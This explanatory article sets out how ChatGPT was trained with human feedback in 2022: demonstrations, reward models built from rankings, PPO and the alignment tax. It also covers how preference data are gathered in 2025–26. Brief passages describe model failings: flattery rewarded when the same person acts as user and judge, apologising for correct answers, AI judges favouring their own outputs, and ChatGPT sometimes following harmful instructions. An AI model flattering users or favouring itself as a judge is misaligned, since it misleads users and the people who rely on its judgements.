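# Training language models for dialogue with human feedback: the ChatGPT method of 2022, its gains and its failures

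## What OpenAI released in 2022 and what it claimed

ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that holds a written conversation with its user. OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company, released it on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview, and within about two months it had 100 million monthly users. It used a large language model, a neural network that produces text. OpenAI had trained this model further on conversations that paid workers wrote and on their rankings of the model's answers. This kind of training is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

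OpenAI's *ChatGPT* (2022) was a short web post subtitled "Optimizing language models for dialogue". Liam Fedus, a scientist who worked on the system, said in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, "We didn't want to oversell it as a big fundamental advance." That was a fair description of the method, since OpenAI had described nearly all of it ten months earlier for another model, InstructGPT.

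### Why a base model does not answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, its parameters, so that the token which really came next in some document gets a higher probability. For a document of tokens x₁, x₂, … x_T, training pushes up the sum

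log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + … + log P(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

over a huge collection of web pages and books. A model with this training and no other is a base model. OpenAI's GPT-3, whose largest version has 175 billion parameters, is one.

That sum has no term for what a user wants. A sample in OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, a post of January 2022, shows the result. The prompt (the text that a user gives the model) was a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 continued with similar requests about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. This is a sensible continuation, because a line like that on a web page may well be one item in a list of exercises, and the next item would then be the most likely text to follow. Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, used much the same example when he spoke to Kahn (2022), in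 *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) give further examples in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper on InstructGPT. When they asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, it wrote three more story assignments. When they asked what a list in a piece of code was for, it gave four multiple-choice options without indicating which was right. They chose these prompts to illustrate the problem, and they note that GPT-3 does answer the code question roughly half the time. So GPT-3 is often able to do what is asked, but the request alone does not reliably get it to do so.

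Users of GPT-3 worked around this by putting text before their request, such as a few questions with good answers, so that an answer became the likely continuation. Finding a good prefix took skill. For their own tests of GPT-3, two InstructGPT researchers competed to find the best prefix, each spending an hour on the search.

Fine-tuning makes the prefix largely unnecessary. It means further training a model that has already learned from a vast body of text, using a much smaller set of text chosen for the behaviour one wants. In its simplest form, supervised fine-tuning, the model is still trained to predict the next token, but the text consists of requests followed by good answers. After enough of these examples, the model predicts that an answer will follow a request.

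Fine-tuning takes far less computation than the first round of training. Ouyang and colleagues report that training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day), while supervised fine-tuning of the 175-billion-parameter model took 4.9 and the version with reinforcement learning took 60. In its January post, OpenAI concluded that the procedure mostly "unlocks" what GPT-3 could already do, because it uses less than 2% of the compute and data of the original training and so can teach the model little that is new. OpenAI inferred this from those amounts, though the half-right answers about code fit it fairly well.

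### A conversation is one long prompt

A text predictor can serve as a chatbot without a separate component for keeping track of the discussion. The conversation can go into the model as a single text, with labels that mark who is speaking. Each message, from the user or the model, is a turn. When the user sends a new message, the software adds it to the earlier turns, and the model continues the text by writing the assistant's next turn.

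OpenAI described this arrangement some months after the release, when it opened the model to outside developers. OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* says that ChatGPT models take a list of messages, but that the input is still processed as one sequence of tokens. Microsoft's *Chat Markup Language ChatML (Preview)* adds that OpenAI trained the model on special tokens that separate the messages, with a system message first to set the context and then alternating user and assistant messages. In its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2024) gives an example in which a message also carries a marker showing that the assistant has finished and control returns to the application.

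The stop sign matters because a model has to learn from training where its turn ends. A base model hasn't learned this, so it may keep writing past its own part. In one sample that Ouyang and colleagues printed, GPT-3 received a single question, wrote an answer, then wrote a new question and answered that too.

It is unclear whether the November 2022 version used exactly these markers. In the release post, OpenAI said only that it had converted the InstructGPT data "into a dialogue format".

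### Three stages, and where they came from

OpenAI's method has three stages. First, paid trainers, whom OpenAI also calls labelers, write demonstrations (example answers or whole conversations), and the language model learns to imitate these examples. Second, trainers compare several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a separate network, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to score answers by predicting which ones trainers would prefer. Third, reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, adjusts the language model so that its answers earn higher scores.

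According to Ouyang and colleagues, RLHF began in 2017, when Christiano and colleagues applied it to simple simulated robots and Atari games. Ziegler and colleagues applied it to language models in 2019, to continue text in a given style and to summarise. Stiennon and colleagues extended the work on summaries in 2020, and Wu and colleagues summarised whole books in 2021. In a separate line of research, Jaques, Yi and Hancock, each with colleagues, published work in 2019 that used human feedback as a reward in dialogue. John Schulman, whom the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel credits with leading the creation of ChatGPT, also helped develop proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm that both InstructGPT and ChatGPT use.

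InstructGPT's contribution was to cover a broad range of tasks. Earlier projects had trained a model for one task, but Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT on whatever OpenAI's customers typed into a public test page. According to the trainers' labels, chat made up only 8.4% of the customer prompts used for the reward model, compared with 45.6% for open-ended writing.

### The four claims

OpenAI (2022) claimed that ChatGPT's dialogue format lets the model answer follow-up questions, admit its mistakes, challenge incorrect premises and reject inappropriate requests.

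A follow-up question is one that makes sense only in light of earlier turns. In an example from the post, a user pastes in some code that misbehaves, ChatGPT asks whether this is all of it, and the user replies that it is just a part and that "the error never surfaces". That reply means little on its own, but ChatGPT connects it with the code from the first message and proposes a fix. The fix is wrong. ChatGPT says the program never closes a certain channel, but the second statement of the pasted code already arranges for it to be closed. The line ChatGPT offers misspells the channel's name, and with the spelling corrected it would close the channel twice, which crashes a program in that language. OpenAI's claim covers only keeping track of the conversation, which does not guarantee a correct answer.

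A false premise is an untrue assumption in a question. A model challenges it by pointing out that it is untrue instead of answering as if it were true. OpenAI's example is a question about Christopher Columbus's arrival in the United States in 2015.

A model admits a mistake when an earlier answer in the conversation was wrong and the model acknowledges this and corrects it. A model that apologises whenever a user objects will look very good at this as long as the user is right, but it will also apologise for correct answers.

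The fourth claim, about inappropriate requests, reflects a change of policy. Ouyang and colleagues had told their trainers to put helpfulness first when producing training data. They let InstructGPT comply with harmful requests and left refusals to later versions.

The phrase "makes it possible" fits some of these behaviours better than others. Answering a follow-up question and admitting a mistake both require more than one turn, so a system that produces one answer and stops can't do them. But challenging a false premise or refusing a request takes only one turn, so InstructGPT could in principle have done either. If ChatGPT does them better, the cause is probably what its trainers wrote and ranked highly, or the model OpenAI started from, rather than the dialogue format. The post gives sample conversations but no measurements of how often ChatGPT behaves in these ways.

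### A sibling of InstructGPT

OpenAI called ChatGPT a "sibling model" to InstructGPT and said it had used the same methods, with slight differences in how it collected the data. The main difference was that trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both user and assistant. Whereas InstructGPT was fine-tuned from GPT-3, ChatGPT started from a model in the later GPT-3.5 series, which finished training in early 2022. That series included a base model and models already trained to follow instructions, and OpenAI did not specify which one it used.

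The phrase "the same methods" is also inexact. OpenAI said in a footnote to its January post that the InstructGPT models it served to customers came from a "similar but slightly different" training method, which it would describe in a forthcoming publication. The paper by Ouyang and colleagues therefore does not describe how OpenAI trained ChatGPT, though it is the best available guide.

### The faults OpenAI named

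In the release post, OpenAI acknowledged several weaknesses. ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible answers that were false or nonsensical. It could fail on a question in one wording and answer it in another. It was often wordy and overused stock phrases. It usually guessed what an ambiguous question meant when it should have asked for clarification. Despite OpenAI's efforts, it would sometimes follow harmful instructions or show bias.

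In the sample with the code, ChatGPT asks for more information in its first reply, which seems at odds with the admission about guessing. Both can be true, but then the samples in the post show what the model could do on a good occasion and are poor evidence of what it usually did.

### What OpenAI disclosed and what it kept back

There was no paper on ChatGPT. The gap is plainest next to what Ouyang and colleagues had published about InstructGPT.

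| | InstructGPT paper | ChatGPT release post |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | GPT-3, in sizes of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters | An unspecified GPT-3.5 model, no size |
| Demonstrations | About 13,000 training prompts | New conversations mixed with the InstructGPT data, no numbers |
| Comparisons | About 33,000 training prompts, four to nine answers to each | Two or more answers to a message, no numbers |
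| Reinforcement learning | About 31,000 prompts, with the full objective | PPO, in "several iterations", no settings |
| Trainers | About 40 contractors, through Upwork and Scale AI | No number, no account of hiring |
| Instructions to trainers | In an appendix | None |
| Results with and without each stage | Yes | None |

The last row shows the biggest obstacle to understanding the three behaviours. Ouyang and colleagues had people rate the base model, the model after demonstrations and the model after reinforcement learning, so a reader can see what each step added. Nobody outside OpenAI can do this for ChatGPT. The post compares ChatGPT's answer about Columbus with InstructGPT's much worse one. But the two systems differ in their starting model and data, and perhaps in details of method, so the comparison cannot show that training on dialogue made the difference.

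In February 2023, after users had complained of biased and offensive outputs, OpenAI published *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* to clarify how it shapes ChatGPT's behaviour. A *Snapshot of ChatGPT model behavior guidelines* contains some of the guidance behind the fine-tuning, on matters such as inappropriate requests and "culture war" topics. The Model Spec followed in 2024 as intended guidance for the researchers and trainers who work on RLHF, and one of its headings is "Express uncertainty". These documents give an idea of what OpenAI wanted from its trainers, but they do not give the number of conversations the trainers wrote, or how many of those contained a false premise or an admission of error. Those would be the most useful figures to have for the three behaviours.

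## How people's examples and rankings become a reward

Demonstrations train the language model directly, while comparisons reach it only through the reward model.

### Writing both sides of a conversation

OpenAI gave model-written suggestions for replies to the trainers who wrote ChatGPT's demonstration conversations. The release post does not say how much of the suggested text the trainers kept. If they kept a lot of it, ChatGPT was partly learning to imitate text that an earlier model wrote and a person approved.

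Converting a single request and answer from the older InstructGPT data into dialogue was presumably simple, since the request becomes the user's turn and the answer becomes the assistant's. But the result is only one exchange, so most of what ChatGPT could learn from demonstrations about later exchanges had to come from the new material.

The InstructGPT demonstrations are also less varied than one would expect from their number. Ouyang and colleagues report that trainers invented the prompts for 11,295 of the 12,725 training examples and customers supplied the other 1,430. The researchers needed invented prompts because people seldom typed plain instructions into GPT-3. Some of these prompts contained an instruction and several worked examples. The researchers turned each one into several training examples by varying which worked examples it showed, so there are fewer distinct tasks than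 training examples. The answers were also short. Half of the demonstrations for trainer-written prompts had 18 tokens or fewer, roughly a sentence, and many were probably just labels such as "positive".

### Scoring only the assistant's words

Supervised fine-tuning keeps the base model's next-token objective, but usually only some of the tokens count. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a study of fine-tuning on openly available data, gives the loss (the quantity that training makes as small as possible) for a conversation with tokens t₁, t₂ and so on. In slightly simplified notation it is

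L = − Σⱼ mⱼ log P(tⱼ | t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁)

where mⱼ is 1 if the token belongs to the assistant and 0 if it belongs to the user. The model still reads the user's words, because they are part of the text on which each probability depends. Training simply doesn't reward the model for predicting them. Engineers call this masking.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends masking prompts because predicting the user's question wastes training signal and the model may memorise prompts instead of learning to respond to them. *Jais and Jais-chat* (2023), on a pair of Arabic-centred models, adds that masking keeps short responses from being at a disadvantage. That effect could be large with data like InstructGPT's, where trainer-written prompts averaged 437 tokens and their answers 38. Without a mask, about 92% of the tokens in the sum would have belonged to prompts.

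There is a further reason when one person writes both sides of a conversation. A trainer playing a confused user writes confused messages on purpose, and the assistant should not learn to produce them.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook updated into September 2026, describes two common practices for conversations with several turns. Some developers compute the loss on every assistant turn, and others compute it only on the last one and treat everything before it as context. The choice matters when the assistant makes a mistake and later corrects it. The trainer has to write the mistake as well as the correction, and if every assistant turn counts, the model is trained to make the mistake too. Counting only the last turn avoids this. OpenAI's post does not mention masking, so it is unclear what the company did for ChatGPT.

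### What imitation can and cannot teach

Imitation is good at teaching form. From a few thousand examples, a model can learn to answer and then stop, roughly how long a reply should be, and what tone to take. It is less clear that the examples teach the link between particular instructions and particular answers. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) tests this by leaving the instructions out of the training data. The model trains on good responses, each preceded only by a marker for the assistant's turn, and the researchers then give it ordinary requests. Any ability to connect requests with answers must come from the base model. As its title indicates, the paper attributes such an ability to base models. This fits OpenAI's view that fine-tuning mostly brings out what GPT-3 could already do.

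The loss is a crude measure of quality, though, because it depends only on the probability of the word the trainer happened to write. Suppose the demonstration reads "The library closes at six". The penalty is the same whether the model puts 20% of its probability on "shuts" and the rest on "closes", or 20% on "seven" and the rest on "six", even though "shuts" is a good synonym and "seven" would misinform the user.

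Ouyang and colleagues found this gap between likelihood and quality. After one pass through the demonstrations, their model's loss on examples it had not seen began to rise, which is normally a reason to stop training. They still trained for 16 passes, because further training improved both the reward model's scores and people's ratings. They also chose the final supervised model by its reward-model score, which predicted human preference better than the loss did.

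A second weakness of imitation is that the model sees no bad answers. Each demonstration gives it one reply to copy, without showing which other replies would have been nearly as good and which would have been terrible. Lambert contrasts this with RLHF, which adjusts the model at the level of the whole response and also trains it to avoid certain kinds of response.

A demonstration is also limited by its writer. The trainer may know things the model does not, or the reverse, which can lead to falsehoods that a later section discusses. The earlier assistant turns in a demonstration are also written carefully by a trainer, perhaps with a model's help, while in real use the model writes them and may make errors. Comparisons help with this second problem because trainers judge the model's own output. They are also easier for trainers. Lambert considers it far easier to tell a good answer from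 a bad one than to write a good one, and gives this as a main reason preference data work so well.

### Ranking one message at a time

OpenAI collected comparisons for ChatGPT from conversations that trainers had held with the chatbot. It picked a model-written message at random, had the model generate several alternatives, and asked trainers to rank them. The trainers were therefore comparing different replies to the same conversation history.

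This produces tidy data, but a ranking of one message doesn't record how the conversation would have continued. Only the original message has a continuation, because the trainer went on chatting after it. A reply that would lead to a good conversation three turns later gets credit for that only if the trainer can foresee it. A question back to the user is the obvious example, because almost all its value lies in the answer it would have drawn out. OpenAI could have had trainers continue the conversation from each alternative, at several times the cost, but it doesn't describe doing so.

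Random selection also keeps rare situations rare in the comparisons, unless trainers create them deliberately or somebody changes the sampling. For example, if only one of the ten model messages in a conversation replies to a user who has wrongly objected to a correct answer, OpenAI's procedure picks that message one time in ten.

In an early interface from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, a worker chatted with the model and chose between two candidate replies as the conversation went along. Lambert notes that when people give a preference at every turn, the conversation usually continues with the reply they chose. The worker therefore sees some of the consequences of each choice, but never those of the rejected reply. The same person is also both user and judge, and Lambert mentions a question, inspired by John Schulman, about whether these roles should be separate to avoid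 rewarding flattery. OpenAI did not specify whether trainers ranked messages from their own conversations.

A ranking also loses some detail of the trainer's judgment. InstructGPT's trainers first rated each answer from 1 to 7 and ticked boxes for faults such as failing to follow the instruction or giving harmful advice. They then ranked the answers and were encouraged to mark ties. But the reward model's loss uses only the order, and the researchers dropped the ties. The training data therefore doesn't show how much better one answer was than another. Anthropic's early work recorded strength of preference on an eight-point scale, but according to Lambert, its reward model was also trained only on which answer won.

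An answer can also win a comparison without being correct. If a trainer ranks four wrong answers, one of them still comes first. Lambert points out that a model can learn from such a comparison, because the best of the four may be clearer or less wrong than the others. But the data then train the model to give answers that are better than the alternatives, which is a weaker target than giving correct ones.

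### From an order to a score

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each answer, including answers that no trainer has seen, and the reward model supplies it. To build one, Ouyang and colleagues took a language model and replaced its last layer, which turns the network's internal state into probabilities for the next token, with a layer that produces one number. The resulting network takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a score r(x, y).

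The scores have to come from comparisons, and the link between them is an old statistical model of preference, the Bradley–Terry model. It assigns each item a positive strength p and assumes that a judge prefers item i to item j with probability pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). Writing each strength as e raised to the power of a score r, and dividing top and bottom by the first term, gives

P(i preferred to j) = e^rᵢ / (e^rᵢ + e^rⱼ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ)) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ)

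where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%. A higher score for i pushes the probability towards 100%.

Training then looks for scores that make the trainers' actual choices as probable as possible. For a pair in which trainers preferred answer y_w to answer y_l, the loss is

loss = − log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

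Suppose the reward model gives one answer a score of 1.2 and another 0.2. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a trainer will prefer the first answer 73% of the time. If the trainer does prefer it, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the trainer prefers the second answer, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the loss. The slope of the loss with respect to the difference has size 0.27 if the trainer prefers the first answer and 0.73 if the trainer prefers the second, so the less expected choice has a stronger effect on the scores.

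The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same prediction and loss as scores of 1.2 and 0.2, so a single score means nothing on its own. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting all the scores so that the trainers' demonstrations averaged 0.

The gap between two answers' scores reflects how reliably people choose one over the other, not how much better that answer is. Suppose two answers differ by a glaring typing error, and 99% of trainers prefer the clean one. The loss is smallest when σ of the gap equals 0.99, which makes the gap about 4.6. Suppose two other answers differ by a serious factual error that is hard to spot, and only 60% of trainers prefer the accurate one. The best-fitting gap is then about 0.4. A perfectly fitted reward model would therefore reward avoiding the typing error over ten times as much as avoiding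 the factual error. The numbers are invented, but the effect follows from the formula, and it matters whenever the faults that trainers notice are not the ones that matter most to the user.

The formula also ranks all answers to a prompt on a single scale. If A scores 1 point above B and B scores 1 point above C, then A must score 2 points above C, which means people should prefer A to C 88% of the time. A real group's preferences may not fit this pattern. If half the group wants a blunt answer and half wants a gentle one, the reward model learns something in between, with no record that the group is split.

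### Many pairs from one prompt

InstructGPT's trainers ranked between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36. Longer rankings use a trainer's time more efficiently, since just over twice as many answers yield six times as many pairs. The 33,207 training prompts would give between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, excluding ties.

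But these pairs are far from independent. In a ranking of nine answers, each answer appears in eight of the 36 pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs from all the prompts into one pool, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, learning peculiarities of the training examples that did not carry over to new ones. Each answer had contributed to as many as eight separate updates, much as if the model had been trained on the data several times.

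Their remedy was to keep all the pairs from one prompt together as a single element of a training batch, the group of examples that the network processes before each update. They averaged the loss over the pairs:

loss = − (1 / number of pairs) × Σ log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

Each answer now contributes to one update per pass, and a prompt with nine answers carries no more weight than a prompt with four. The change also saves a good deal of computation, because the network scores each of the nine answers once and the 36 differences are found by subtraction. Treating the pairs separately would mean running the network again for every pair. The researchers report that the change made the reward model much more accurate on unseen comparisons. They trained for only one pass, with 64 prompts and up to 2,304 pairs in a batch, because further passes quickly made the model worse.

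OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters even for the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT. A larger reward model could predict preferences somewhat better, but training it was less stable, and using it would have required much more computation during reinforcement learning.

### How well the score predicts people

InstructGPT's figures are the nearest evidence for ChatGPT. Its 40 or so contractors did the human work on these prompts.

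| Stage | Training prompts written by trainers | Training prompts from customers | What people added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written answer |
| Comparisons | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of four to nine model answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

No person looks at the answers during the last stage of training. The language model can learn what the trainers wanted on those 31,144 prompts only through the reward model's estimate.

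Two trainers comparing the same pair of answers agreed 72.6% of the time, so they disagreed on more than one comparison in four. Random choices would agree 50% of the time. A separate group, hired from the same suppliers but without a screening test, agreed with one another 77.3% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues call these rates quite high for such a complex task. In OpenAI's earlier work on summaries, researchers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

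To test how well reward models predict the choices of people who did not train them, the researchers split their trainers into five groups, trained the models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of their own trainers 72.4% of the time and those of the held-out group 69.6% of the time. The small drop suggests that the models had learned more than the quirks of individuals. The test is limited, though, because the held-out group had passed the same screening, read the same instructions and taken questions to the same researchers. This makes their choices easier to predict than those of outsiders.

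Agreement between two people is not a ceiling on how well a model can predict one of them, so the reward model's score of 72.4% may be well below the limit set by human disagreement, even though two trainers agree only 72.6% of the time. Suppose that every pair has a majority answer and that each trainer independently picks it with the same probability a. Two trainers then agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², which equals 0.726 when a is about 0.84. A model that always predicted the majority answer would therefore be right about 84% of the time. This simplifies real disagreement, since some pairs split people evenly and others hardly at all.

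InstructGPT's paper is unusual in giving a figure for agreement between its raters. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), which concerns safety testing of AI in mental health, cites a review of the major RLHF papers in which most methods sections had no such statistics.

### Whose preferences the reward model learns

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned their model to the preferences of a particular group of paid workers, whose choices depended on the instructions, on the job and on who was paying. They also listed the other people who had shaped the data. The researchers wrote the instructions and settled hard cases in a shared chat room. Customers supplied most of the prompts for the comparisons, and OpenAI had admitted these customers from a waiting list that began with its employees' contacts. The researchers did not claim that any of these groups was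 the right source of preferences, and they thought it impossible to train one system to everyone's preferences at once.

Information about the workers comes only from a voluntary survey that 19 of them answered. Of those, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three-quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a degree. The data were at least 96% English.

OpenAI also chose its workers partly for their agreement with its researchers. Candidates ranked sample answers and flagged sensitive text, and the researchers compared the results with their own labels, using 75% agreement as a loose cut-off. The researchers' preferences therefore influenced the data through both the choice of workers and the instructions. This probably makes the comparisons more consistent, but it also makes the workers' agreement harder to treat as independent support for the researchers' view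 of a good answer.

To save money, most comparisons were labelled by only one contractor, so the data rarely shows where contractors disagreed. Where people are divided, the reward model is trained on one person's preference for one prompt and another person's for a similar prompt, and it fits something close to the average. Ouyang and colleagues note that the average may be the wrong target. For text that mainly affects a minority group, for instance, it might be better to give more weight to contractors from that group.

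Averaging votes assumes that each vote expresses a preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that this is often untrue. They draw on sixty years of behavioural research in which people answered questions on which they had no opinion, or formed a preference on the spot from the way the question was asked. Removing highly inconsistent raters from two RLHF datasets reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

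Ghafouri and colleagues found that the raters' inconsistency was biased in one direction, so collecting more data of the same kind would not remove it, whereas random errors would tend to cancel out. Their figures are for judgements of harm, and they argue that such failures are common for judgements about values. It would be a mistake to apply the 18.6% to a comparison of two answers about, say, a bug in a program. But a trainer who doesn't know the programming language may also answer without having an opinion. InstructGPT's trainers had instructions to skip tasks beyond their expertise, which helps only if they recognise those tasks.

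*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), a paper on the range of people's preferences, still names "whose human feedback?" as the first problem with RLHF. It also says that most providers rely heavily on RLHF and disclose little about how they use it.

### How developers gather preferences in 2025 and 2026

Hired people are still part of the process, and the industry has become larger and more expensive. Lambert writes that a typical contract with a data supplier lasts about six weeks, with weekly deliveries, and that a smaller one costs about $500,000. Buyers expect to discard more of the early batches because the instructions are still changing. Customers who need mathematics or programming data have to book weeks ahead. Much of the remaining demand for human work is for tasks at the edge of what models can do, where an ordinary contractor would struggle to judge the answer. This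 suggests a move towards specialists, although suppliers and buyers publish very little about who the workers are.

Developers also need fresh comparisons for each new model, because a reward model is most reliable on answers like those it was trained on, and a new model writes differently from the old one. OpenAI's several iterations for ChatGPT fit this pattern, as do the 14 rounds of collection Meta reported for Llama 2.

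Chat products now collect judgements from users too. They invite a thumbs up or down on a reply, and sometimes show two replies side by side and ask which is better. These users have real questions of their own, whereas InstructGPT's trainers had to guess what a customer had meant. But a thumbs up or down rates only one answer, so it does not fit the pairwise loss and needs a different training method. Side-by-side choices fit the loss but can be very noisy. Lambert shows a pair ChatGPT once offered him whose replies had nearly the same content. Some companies may use these choices only to evaluate models, not to train them, and outsiders usually can't tell.

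The largest change is that language models now make many of the comparisons themselves. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a well-known early version, a model reads two answers and a written principle, then picks the answer that fits the principle better. The model's choices replace the trainers', and the rest of the procedure stays the same. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while one from a leading AI model costs less than a cent. At those prices, 33,000 comparisons would cost at least $33,000 from people and less than $330 from a model.

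Lambert's rule of thumb is that human comparisons have high noise and low bias, while AI comparisons have low noise and high bias. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines an AI judge as biased when, for a given prompt and pair of answers, its probability of preferring the first answer differs from people's. Suppose that 60% of people prefer a plain paragraph to a bulleted list, but the judge prefers the paragraph only 40% of the time. A reward model trained on a million of the judge's comparisons will learn very precisely that lists are better. A few thousand human comparisons would give a rougher estimate of how often people prefer the paragraph, but it would probably be above 50%.

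Lambert also reports research in which models prefer their own answers to those of other models, which is a problem when they are used as judges. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) presents a system for getting useful preference data with less human labelling, and similarly cautions that the system may amplify the biases of its prompts, annotators or judges.

One response has been to give the judge a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a particular prompt, and have it check an answer against each item. Lambert's example is a request for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition, with ten criteria, including that the answer list exactly five artefacts and that each come from a different culture and period. A rubric states the criteria that a trainer ranking answers would weigh without writing down, so anyone can read and dispute them. But a language model often writes the rubric too, so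 whose preferences it reflects depends on who instructs that model. Mathematics may not need a judge, since a program can check the result and mark the correct answer as preferred.

AI models have replaced people more in writing demonstrations than in comparing answers. Lambert thinks strong models now write better example answers than most people can write in quantity, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. For comparisons, academic studies often find that AI judgements work about as well as human ones, but the leading companies still treat their human data as a competitive advantage. Some researchers combine the two, sending the difficult cases to people and the rest to a model. The proportions of human and AI data used for the best-known chatbots are not public.

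## Optimising the model against the reward

In the last stage of training, OpenAI used the reward model's scores for answers to change the language model that wrote them. Researchers call the language model a policy at this stage because they treat it as a probability distribution over the answers it could give to a prompt.

### One round of training

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT in rounds at this stage. In each round, a program drew 512 customer prompts, and the policy generated one answer to each, picking every token at random according to its probability. The reward model scored each answer in light of its prompt. The program subtracted a penalty that depended on how far the policy had moved from the supervised model it started as. It then adjusted the policy to make answers with a good net score more probable, and drew another batch of prompts. The 500 rounds produced 256,000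 answers from only about 31,000 different prompts, so each prompt came up roughly eight times.

Each episode consists of one prompt and one answer. The reward model scores the answer when it ends, so nothing the user might have said next can affect the score. For ChatGPT, the prompt was presumably the conversation so far and the answer was the assistant's next message. Rewarding the model for how the whole conversation went would require a different setup.

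The penalty for one answer is β log(π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)), where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to answer y after prompt x, and π_SFT(y|x) is the probability under the supervised model. The coefficient β was 0.02 for InstructGPT, which makes the penalty quite lenient. If an answer has become ten times as probable, the penalty is 0.02 × log 10, or about 0.05. A reward gap of that size corresponds to trainers preferring the higher-scoring answer about 51% of the time. But the penalty adds up over tokens. If each token in a 100-token answer has become 1.65 times as probable, the total penalty is one point of reward.

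If the policy gives an answer less probability than the supervised model did, the logarithm is negative and the penalty becomes a bonus. But the logarithm's average over the answers the policy generates can't be negative. This average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, so the deduction is called the KL penalty.

### How PPO limits each update

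Each round scores answers that the policy generated before the update. If the update changes the policy a lot, those answers are no longer typical of it, and their scores are a poor guide for improving it. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced PPO, addresses this by removing the incentive for large changes.

PPO first measures whether an answer did better than expected. A second network, the value function, estimates from the text so far how much reward the answer will earn. The difference between the actual result and this estimate gives each token an advantage A, which is positive if the result was better than expected. OpenAI started InstructGPT's value function as a copy of the 6-billion-parameter reward model.

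Let ρ be the token's probability under the policy being updated, divided by its probability when the answer was written. For each token, PPO maximises

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where "clip" replaces any ρ outside the range with the nearest end of it. OpenAI set ε to 0.2. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.10 and a positive advantage. Raising its probability to 0.12 increases the objective, but raising it further brings nothing more. With a negative advantage, the incentive to lower the probability stops at 0.08. The minimum matters when an update has gone the wrong way. If the good token's probability has fallen to 0.05, the unclipped term is the smaller one, so training still pushes the probability back up.

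*Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes clipping as a way to approximate a firm limit on each update with less computation than older methods that enforced one. Clipping discourages a large move within one round, while the KL penalty depends on the policy's total distance from the supervised model. Without the penalty, 500 small moves could still take the policy far from that model.

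### The full objective and the alignment tax

The complete InstructGPT objective has one more term:

maximise E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ) ] + γ E[ log π(z) ]

E stands for an average. The first average is over customer prompts x and the policy's answers y, where r(x, y) is the reward model's score. The second is over passages z from GPT-3's original training text, and it is the same next-token objective used in that training. The coefficient γ was 27.8. OpenAI used eight passages of that text for every answer, which doubled the training time.

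The company added this term because training on rewards alone had made the model worse at several standard tests. Ouyang and colleagues call such a loss an alignment tax, and they worried that a large one would give people a reason to prefer models without this training. The table gives their results for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt contained no worked examples.

| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised model | RL without the old text | RL with the old text |
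|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2, questions about a passage (F1) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP, questions that need reasoning over a passage (F1) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English translation (BLEU) | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a sensible continuation (% correct) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

F1 and BLEU both measure overlap with a reference answer, and higher is better. The old text recovers most of the loss on SQuAD and translation, and on HellaSwag it takes the model past GPT-3. On DROP it recovers very little. But when the prompt included four worked passages, the DROP scores were 35.3 for GPT-3, 27.8 for reinforcement learning alone and 33.3 with the old text, so the size of the tax depends a good deal on how one asks. The supervised model had also lost ground on DROP without any reinforcement learning. (It isn't quite the model from which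 reinforcement learning started, which had seen the demonstrations for two passes rather than 16.)

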